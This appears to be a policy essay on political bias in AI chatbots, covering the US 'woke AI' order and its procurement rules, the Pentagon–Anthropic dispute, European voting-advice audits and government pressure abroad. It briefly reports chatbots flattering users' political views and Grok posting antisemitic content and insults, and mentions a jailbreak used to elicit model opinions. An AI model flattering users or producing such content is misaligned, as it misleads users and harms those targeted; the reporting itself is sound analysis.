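The order defines DEI broadly. Its definition covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which hardly anyone would defend, but also "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Psychologists publish experiments on unconscious bias, and a model could hardly summarize those experiments without incorporating the concept in some sense.

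Section 3 sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". One, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle would favor answering that the evidence is inconclusive when a user asks whether the death penalty deters murder.

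"Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the order. Much of the leftward lean that researchers measure seems to come from training text and ratings that nobody chose for their politics, so a developer could probably obey the order and still sell a model that leans left. The exception for visible judgments is also wide, so a company that sold an openly partisan chatbot and published its instructions might well comply.

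The order binds the heads of federal agencies and places no duty on companies that sell nothing to the government. Section 1 states that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. The order sets no fine, but a vendor that breaks those terms, fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time and loses the contract must pay the "decommissioning costs", the cost of taking the system out of service.

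The order also gives private parties no right to enforce it in court, so someone who thinks an agency has bought a biased model can't sue under it.

### The budget office's memorandum

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run, and gave it 120 days. Its director signed memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the two principles mostly into a duty to hand over documents. Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for:

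- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use of the model justifies it, for example if the public will use the model. It might request the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, or the results of political bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado and the European Union.

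Under the memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights or other sensitive technical data "where practicable". It exempts national security systems (though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there), models under free open-source licenses, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Unless the budget office decides otherwise, the memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027, more than a year before the next presidential inauguration.

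The memorandum doesn't define "ideological dogma" or set a score a model must reach. When Vought restated the neutrality principle, he dropped the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that "woke" appears only where the memorandum cites the order's title, even though David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had described DEI as the order's main target.

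The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) says that the guidance forbids no particular model and that many developers already publish some of this information. But the government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, and the firm still considers the guidance the most significant federal regulation of AI up to then. Agencies are supposed to label the relevant requirements "material" to payment. A vendor that misdescribed how its model was trained could then face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. For a large contractor, this may be a bigger worry than decommissioning costs.

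### How agencies applied it in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. The strict first draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems may not favor, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Jenner & Block explained that the June draft let the government test a model without warning, using benchmarks it would disclose only when it took action against the vendor. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

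The version that became mandatory on 19 October is much milder. Will (2026) describes the changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Clause in force since October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality | No favoring "ideological dogmas", with DEI named | No embedding of partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
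| Suspending a model | Until the government is satisfied | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's decommissioning costs | "Reasonable" costs | A cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

A vendor that lost its contract for cause would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. Vendors must also warn the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, but vendors must still supply documents tied to those principles on request.

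In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the retreat with "Hallelujah" and took it as a sign of how unworkable the requirement had been. Corynne McSherry of EFF was less relieved, because the government still reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and she doesn't know exactly what that means. Her worry is reasonable. If an employee asks for a summary of a city's housing history and the model mentions racial segregation, officials may disagree about whether that is unsolicited ideology or part of the history.

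The Pentagon followed with guidance on AI procurement on 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the department's head of contracting policy called compliance mandatory and sent buyers three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for instructing bidders and one for the contract. Each part of the department can adapt the templates' language to the risk of the purchase.

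None of this coverage mentions an agency refusing or ending a contract under the order. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since a bid that fails over paperwork can easily stay private. Still, the procedures are so new that a dispute has had little time to lead to termination.

xAI's Grok is the closest thing to a test case. In August 2025, a month after the chatbot had praised Hitler, the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the budget office to keep Grok out of government under the order. Weeks later, GSA signed a deal to offer Grok to all agencies for 42 cents each, FedScoop reported. Public Citizen (2025) wrote again in October, arguing that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had admitted in testimony that Grok's reported behavior contradicts the order. Public Citizen (2026) complained in February that GSA was still offering Grok.

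A defender of the purchase could say that xAI removed the faulty instructions within a day, and that the order gives vendors time to fix problems. Public Citizen says the failures have continued. A member of its coalition concluded in Lawfare that the administration seems to accept certain biases. The episode doesn't prove favoritism, because the government hasn't publicly punished any other company under the order either, but it is unclear what would trigger the order if Grok's record doesn't.

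### Arguments for and against the order

The best argument for the order is that the government is a customer, and customers can specify what they want to buy. Federal employees can't campaign for a candidate while on duty, and it would be odd if the software that drafts their letters could. Taxpayers who reject progressive ideas about race or gender also have a fair complaint about paying for a tool that promotes them. The burden on vendors is small because they mostly have to hand over documents, many of them already written. Buyers on the left should want to see those documents too.

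Critics object that the order lists half a dozen progressive concepts as examples of bias and no conservative ones. Its two principles can also conflict. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed research on the death penalty and found that in 82% of the studies the victim's race affected who was charged with capital murder or sentenced to death. A Justice Department analyst who asks a model about this should get that finding under the "truth-seeking" principle. But if the model calls the finding evidence of systemic racism, it uses a concept the order lists as an example of bias.

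A fair reading of the standard would allow the answer, since reporting research isn't "manipulating" a response in favor of a dogma. But vendors don't know who will interpret the standard. EPIC and its coalition partners argue that leaving it undefined gives officials wide discretion and could push developers to fit their models to the political aims of whoever is in power. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the October clause leaves officials some room to coerce vendors, though less than before.

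Conservatives also have reason to worry about this, because a Democratic president could keep the order almost word for word, replace "DEI" with "climate denial", and use the same tests and contract terms. The memorandum will expire, which offers some protection, but the order has no expiry date, and GSA's clause stays in force until GSA withdraws or replaces it.

### Buying speech and punishing it

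When an agency puts a chatbot on its website, the chatbot's answers are in effect the agency's own, and the government may choose its own message. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on the condition that the funded program gave no abortion counseling.

That freedom has limits. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the program the money paid for. In 1996 it held that a Kansas county could not drop its trash hauler for criticizing the county board.

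If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys an assistant from a company to answer questions about benefits, it can surely require that assistant to offer no opinion on abortion. If it also required the company's public chatbot to offer none, it would be using the contract to control speech it hadn't bought. If it canceled the contract because the company's chief executive had criticized the president, it would be treating the company much as the county treated the trash hauler.

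The order mostly stays within the first of these. It is weakest where it asks for models "developed in accordance with" its principles, because companies usually train one model for all their customers, so a change made for the government can reach everyone. Vendors can avoid some of this by giving an agency its own system prompt. They can also disclose an ideological judgment instead of removing it, which the order expressly allows. A company would probably have to lose a contract before a court could rule on any of these arguments.

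The FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026 is legally much riskier because it covers companies that don't sell to the government. The FTC's theory is that hidden ideological steering deceives consumers, and PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that obeying a state law would not excuse such steering. The theory is strongest where a company has promised objectivity and secretly trained its AI for something else, since the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising.

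Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, replied that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. He also cited a Supreme Court case that gave video games full First Amendment protection, and Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. In Moody, the Court was discussing how social media companies arrange other people's posts, and it seems unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is its developer's speech in the same way. A company's written rules for its assistant look much like an editorial policy, but no editor reads the assistant's answer before the user does.

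EFF adds that the proposal's vagueness invites "jawboning", in which officials use informal pressure to get what they want. A company that can't tell which answers are illegal may soften any answer that could annoy the Commission. CyberScoop reported that opponents came from all sides of the political spectrum. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not said whether or when it would adopt a final version.

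### State attorneys general and Democratic proposals

Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried a similar theory first. In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots responded to a request to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office objected that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last, even though he had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor what goes into their systems, and warned that they might have broken the state's consumer-protection law.

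The request called for judgment as well as historical facts, although he described it as "a straightforward historical question". People who agree on every event could still rank the five presidents differently, depending on how much weight they give the embassy's move compared with a president's remarks or the company he keeps. A chatbot that gives a firm ranking can be criticized for taking sides, but it is worse for a state official to threaten legal action until the ranking improves, because he is using the law to protect a politician's reputation.

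Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Bailey's complaint was the logical opposite of one by another Republican, House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan. Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products. Both men accuse AI companies of working against conservatives, but Jordan wants less government interference and Bailey wants more.

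Most state investigations of chatbots concern harms other than political bias. A coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) lists advertising, health data, minors and sycophancy among the subjects, but not political answers. The questions about sycophancy could indirectly lead to political answers, since assistants also flatter their users' political views.

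Democrats have mostly tried to regulate what AI systems do to people rather than the opinions they express. Colorado's dispute over AI in hiring and lending began with a Democratic bill. In Congress, Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 would have barred algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, including by disparate impact, and required independent audits. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws.

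Conservatives can fairly answer that these proposals also reflect values. A ban on disparate impact reflects one side of the argument over equal treatment and equal outcomes, and a developer may have to change a model's outputs to comply. But requiring a lender to explain a gap in its loan approvals is different from requiring a company to explain why its chatbot ranked a president last, because a loan approval is a decision about a person and the ranking is an opinion.

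### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes what followed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary (now called Secretary of War), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The General Services Administration also dropped Anthropic from its contract programs.

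Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The split didn't follow party lines, since Republican presidents had appointed all three judges.

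This dispute was over whether software should be able to kill without a human decision, whether the state may watch its own citizens on a large scale, and who should settle such questions. These were different values from the ones in Trump's order, and nobody complained about what Claude tells people about race or abortion. Who should decide probably mattered most. An official could oppose mass surveillance and still think that elected leaders, not a supplier, should set the limits within the law. Anthropic's supporters could reply that the law often lags behind what new technology makes possible, and that a company may decline to sell its work for purposes it finds wrong.

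The two sides don't match the usual political camps either. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a Democrat and former CIA director, supported Anthropic alongside Catholic theologians, who argued that the company's position conforms with Church teaching. Critics like Vance, who finds AI companies too secular, would need to account for the theologians' support.

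The case also shows how a purchasing decision can become a punishment. Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) gives the conservative reading, that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is a good reason not to buy Claude, but the designation also restricts defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic told the full court in October that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The majority had held that the department had "ample support" for finding that integrating Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk, whether the department or a contractor did the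 integrating.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected in late November that the full D.C. Circuit would rehear Anthropic’s case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Legally, the conflict has little to do with Executive Order 14319, which allows exceptions for national security systems. In practice, GSA's first draft clause linked the two. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that the draft combined the neutrality principles with a requirement that vendors allow "any lawful Government purpose". A company reading it in March had just seen the government cut off a competitor over the lawful-purpose requirement, and might well have taken the neutrality principles more seriously as a result.

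### Whether the companies changed

AI companies made some changes soon after the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused political quizzes that its predecessor had answered. OpenAI published its test of political bias in October, and Anthropic published its own in November. The timing suggests that the companies wanted to be able to show they took the issue seriously.

The order may not have caused these changes. OpenAI had told its models to "assume an objective point of view" in February 2025, five months before the order, and Grok shifted to the right two weeks before Trump signed it. Companies also have commercial reasons to be acceptable to conservatives, who are a large share of their customers. The companies may also have influenced the government. The budget office's December memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example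 of a bias evaluation, a method Anthropic had published the month before.

Chatbots' answers show no general move to the right. Brookings found no such shift among mainstream chatbots other than Grok. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, almost a year after the order, OpenAI's model gave exclusively left-leaning arguments somewhat more often than the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with little prospect of federal contracts. If the order had pushed OpenAI far towards balance, its model should have been more balanced than DeepSeek's. Google's model was much more balanced than DeepSeek's, but users had already rated Google's models as near neutral in a study from spring 2025, before the order.

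These comparisons use different tests and different models, so they could miss a modest effect. A better study would put the same questions to the models each company sold in June 2025 and a year later, and include companies that don't sell to the government, though companies may already have withdrawn some of the older models.

Companies also seem to face little direct financial pressure to change their chatbots. xAI charges 42 cents per agency, so the most it could owe in decommissioning costs under GSA's new cap would be about ten cents. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please the federal government is more likely to be concerned about larger contracts, export rules, lawsuits or what happened to Anthropic, and it would have no reason to announce the change.

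## Disputes outside the United States

American tests mostly sort answers into left, right and balanced, which suits a country where nearly every legislator belongs to one of two parties. Elsewhere a dispute may involve a dozen parties, or a question that divides both the left and the right. Catalan independence, one of the topics in Timoneda's audit, has supporters in both camps. Some governments can also punish an answer more directly than the American procurement rules allow.

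### Germany and Switzerland: questionnaires and real votes

The leftward lean of AI models on questionnaires also appears in Europe. German researchers often measure it with the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections. Users mark 30 to 40 statements, such as "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes", as agree, disagree or neutral, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports more than 21 million visits to the site for the 2021 federal election.

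*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested three models on policy statements for the 2025 German federal election. Their average agreement was 79% with the Greens and about 76% with both the Social Democrats and the Left Party. Agreement with the center-right CDU was below half, and agreement with the right-wing AfD ranged from 25% to 32%. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found a similar order for ChatGPT-4, with 74% agreement for the Greens, 50% for the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, and 37% for the AfD.

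The Wahl-O-Mat gives half credit when one side is neutral and the other isn't, so a user who clicked "neutral" every time would score at least 50% with every party. A score just under 50% with the CDU therefore indicates distance from the party, not disagreement on every issue. The three left-of-center parties also share many positions, so a model that agrees with one will usually score well with the others. GPT-4o gave its "opinions" only after the researchers used a simple jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, so a German who asked it normally might never have seen them.

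Switzerland allows a better test, because its citizens vote on specific federal proposals up to four times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, on 67 questions from the voting guide Smartvote. All the models were close together, to the left of the parliament's center. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused to vote 98% of the time in German, which left eight models to analyze.

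On the questionnaire, these models agreed with the Social Democrats four points more than with The Centre, a moderate party with Christian-democratic roots, but in the referendums they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it took in the referendums.

The scoring explains some of the drop in agreement. Smartvote accepts "rather yes" (75) and "rather no" (25) as well as yes (100) and no (0), and Barmettler calculated

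agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

A model that answers "rather yes" when a party says no still gets 44 points out of 100. On a ballot, it would have to answer yes and would get none. But this difference in scoring doesn't easily explain why agreement fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and by only 6 for the FDP, a center-right liberal party.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that tends to reject real bills because of their trade-offs votes with those parties less often. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral, which voted yes on only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals, but it fits the other six models less well because they voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time.

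Memory could also contribute to the move to the center. GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of the 48 votes, and it may have read about many of them in training. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, though the two models he describes in detail had only eight such votes each. He also argues that remembering results can't explain the move, because a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. This argument seems insufficient, because centrist parties are usually on the winning side of Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would look centrist.

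Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals. German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but the models' shifts between languages didn't follow that divide. Two citizens who asked Mistral about the same proposal in different languages could get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to Swiss politics.

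### The Netherlands: fifteen parties, two favorites

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the national data protection authority tested chatbots as voting advisers. According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the authority wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat, and asked for voting advice. It compared the advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established guides that match voters to parties based on their answers to about 30 questions.

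In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the share was over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split between the two parties, and Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) gives their standing in the polls.

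| | PVV | GroenLinks-PvdA | All other parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots' first choice | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| Opinion polls before the election | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| An adviser that matched every profile to its own party | 7% | 7% | 87% |

The last row follows from the design. Fifteen parties held seats, and each had the same number of profiles, so a perfect adviser would have named each party about one time in fifteen. (The rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

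Suppose a researcher gave the chatbots a single left–right score, counting each recommendation of the PVV as +1, each of GroenLinks-PvdA as −1 and everything else as 0. The chatbots would average +0.05, which looks almost perfectly neutral, and the perfect adviser would score 0. But a supporter of the Christian Democrats (CDA) would notice a large difference between them, because the chatbots almost never recommended that party, even when a profile matched its views exactly. The same was true of the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which draws much of its support from voters with a migrant background.

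Adding a "center" category would account for the Christian Democrats but not the SGP, which is well to the right on many moral questions. The chatbots directed voters whose views matched these parties to a bigger party on roughly the same side. An American-style audit would count that as identifying the voter's politics correctly.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that chatbots favor large parties because these are a safe choice when predicting likely text, and that chatbots struggle to tell similar parties apart. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain well why they recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since it was a fairly new right-wing party that had received comparatively little media coverage. The profiles also matched a single party more closely than most real voters do. Voters often agree with one party on housing and another on immigration, so the test doesn't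 measure how often the chatbots would mislead users.

In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), only 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. In Denmark too, ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favor certain parties when users ask whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

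The Dutch authority urged companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the government was cautious about going further. In a letter to parliament, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026), the interior minister reported talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about reliable election information. Nine days later he answered questions from an MP of the small ChristenUnie party, published as *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026). He said the state had stayed out of voting guides because it should be neutral in elections, and that no Dutch body had the power to act against an unreliable AI guide. He was looking into whether the state should have a role. One such guide, a website built on Claude, had already gone offline. Its maker called it an interesting experiment that still had too many flaws, according to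 the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

### What "balanced" means with many parties

A chatbot can give each side a paragraph when a country has two parties, but with fifteen parties, a 150-word answer leaves ten words for each, which is hardly enough to name a policy. A company can handle this in several ways, each of which favors some parties over others.

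It could divide the space by votes or seats. Broadcasters often do something like this during elections, and readers wouldn't have to read at length about parties with almost no support. But this method gives the largest parties the most publicity because they are already large. Polls also change. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots recommended much less often than the two favorites, won the most votes in October 2025.

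A company could instead organize the answer by argument. Parties can only be for, against or undecided on whether the EU should levy its own taxes, so two or three paragraphs might cover them all. But parties can reach the same position for very different reasons. A nationalist might reject EU taxes because he wants a weaker EU, and a free-market liberal because she wants lower taxes. If the paragraph against these taxes gives only the nationalist's reason, the answer will look balanced but leave out the liberal's view.

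Voting advice needs a different standard, because the user wants one recommendation or a ranking. The fairest standard is probably equal accuracy, meaning that a supporter of a small party should be as likely to get the right match as a supporter of a large one. This is close to what the Dutch authority tested. The chatbot could still recommend some parties more often than others, since some have far more supporters. The company would have to publish its error rate for each party, not just an average.

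Even ordering the parties from left to right takes judgment. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes Switzerland's Green Liberals as "center-left" but puts them in its center group. For more than half of the 66 models in Barmettler's study, agreement with the parties on the questionnaire did not decline steadily from left to right, most often because the models agreed most with the Green Liberals. A researcher would therefore find a stronger left lean in the same answers by counting the party as left instead of center.

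People who agree that a chatbot should be neutral between parties can still disagree about whether it should be neutral about the rules those parties compete under. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in German public administration, treats the two separately. One part uses 4,788 positions that 64 parties took in the last four federal elections. Another examines how models' answers reflect the central values of the German constitution. An AI assistant for civil servants could therefore be even-handed about tax policy while treating human dignity as settled. Most Germans would probably accept this in principle, but they might differ over what dignity requires in a dispute over asylum, and a party whose positions fare badly under the constitutional test may call the test partisan.

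### When a government can punish the answer

In February 2024 an Indian journalist asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", according to South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India*. According to Nover's *A warning from India*, Gemini cited the Hindu nationalism of Modi's party, the BJP, its crackdown on dissent, and its violence against religious minorities. When asked the question about Donald Trump, Gemini suggested a Google search.

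Modi's supporters called the answer biased, and some users on X saw a leftist, anti-Hindu slant. Their best argument was that if Gemini wouldn't discuss whether Trump is a fascist, it had no obvious reason to discuss whether Modi is. Modi's critics could reply that the answer only reported what some experts think, and that the mistake was evading the question about Trump. Both sides would then want consistency, but Modi's supporters would have Gemini answer neither question and his critics would have it answer both. The screenshots were also weak evidence of a fixed policy, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, as the technology policy expert Pranesh Prakash pointed out in Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*.

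Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology and a member of the BJP, claimed that Gemini's answer violated India's internet rules and several provisions of the criminal code (Deccan Herald, 2024). Google told an Indian newspaper that it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini might not always be reliable. In March, with a national election approaching, the government advised AI platforms to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination" or threaten the electoral process (Internet Governance Project, 2024). An opposition voter might want the same rule but would have good reason to doubt that a BJP minister should decide what counts as bias against the party.

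On 9 July 2025, the same week Grok praised Hitler, a court in Ankara, Turkey, blocked some of the chatbot's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) puts the number at about 50. The court did not block the whole chatbot, although some headlines suggested it had. Such insults are a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, according to The New Arab's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan*.

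These protections don't all serve the same camp. Many secular Turks who oppose Erdoğan revere Atatürk, while religious conservatives care more about insults to Islam. A defender of the ruling could therefore say that it shielded both groups from abuse. But a president is also a politician who runs for office, and a law against insulting him makes harsh criticism riskier than praise. A chatbot that gave both sides of his record would face legal risk only for the criticism.

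Poland's government was also angry about Grok, but had to take its complaint elsewhere. Polskie Radio reported that Grok had called Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor and accused him of selling the country to Germany and the EU. The second accusation is familiar from his nationalist opponents. Notes from Poland reported that Grok also insulted Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister from the main nationalist party, PiS. Counting Grok's insults by party would not show that its attack on Tusk also repeated a political argument.

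PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* reports that Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, threatened to ban X in Poland. He formally asked the European Commission, in a letter, to investigate under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* describes the letter as a response to Grok's antisemitic posts, which were a stronger ground than rudeness to a prime minister. The Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting, according to Swindle's (2025) *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*, and xAI removed offensive posts. Sending the case to Brussels kept the politicians Grok had insulted from judging it, though it didn't make the outcome neutral.

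The easiest way for a company to respond to this kind of pressure is to have its chatbot refuse questions about whoever is in power. Even if a test scored those refusals as neutral, they would help the government if the chatbot still answered questions about the opposition, because voters would hear criticism only of the opposition. Auditors could check for this by asking the same hostile question about the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, then repeating it after an election in which the two swap roles.

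## Whether an AI system can be politically neutral

A chatbot that refuses every question about whoever is in power is neutral in one sense, but it also helps the government. Gaus wrote in *Liberal Neutrality* that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is a lot of confusion about what "it" is. People arguing about AI are similarly confused, and use the word to mean at least four different things.

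### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the assistant describes two positions in a 60-word paragraph each, without choosing between them. The first is that a woman has the right to make decisions about her own body, and that bans drive some women to unsafe procedures. The second is that a fetus is a human being whose life the law should protect.

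If neutrality means having no intention to favor a side, an AI system's answer is neutral as long as the company wasn't trying to help either side. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* explains the weakness of this test as applied to governments. Legislators might make one church official without believing its teachings, because they expect the connection to make the state more respected. Most people would say that the state had taken a side, even though the legislators' reasons have nothing to do with the merits of the religion. Similarly, a company might tilt its abortion answers towards whichever side buys more subscriptions. Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" leaves this gap open, because it covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally.

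*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that equal effect on both sides is the wrong goal for a neutral AI system. By that standard, an answer about abortion would fail if, among 100 undecided readers, 15 came to support legal abortion and 5 came to oppose it. A model trained to leave people's votes unchanged would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Philosophers who defend state neutrality generally mention equal effects only to set the idea aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

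Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide that researchers built on nonpartisan data and tested in an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide rated it as unbiased and were better at choosing candidates who matched their policy preferences than voters who relied on their usual sources. If the guide helped one party more than the other, that unequal effect might be harmless, since it is hard to identify a fault in the guide.

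The abortion answer gives both sides equal space. This resembles what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, in which the state gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance. Equal space is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of help because a company could fill one side's 60 words with that side's worst arguments.

The last meaning is equal acceptance, which requires asking people on both sides what they think of the AI's answer. An answer about abortion fails this test if 70% of those who support legal abortion approve of it but only 50% of those who oppose legal abortion do.

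The company could try to fix this by giving opponents of abortion 80 words and supporters 40. The two sides would then get unequal space, and the company would have deliberately helped one of them. It might also have changed which side undecided readers move toward. A company that promises neutrality therefore has to say which kind it means.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. Some of its premises are much stronger than others.

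Some argue that every response to a political topic takes some kind of position, since even neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. This is true but doesn't seem to prove much. Patten points out that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. In his example, if the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, it is still neutral between the two. A company that values tolerance can likewise be neutral between the two sides on abortion, though not between tolerance and intolerance.

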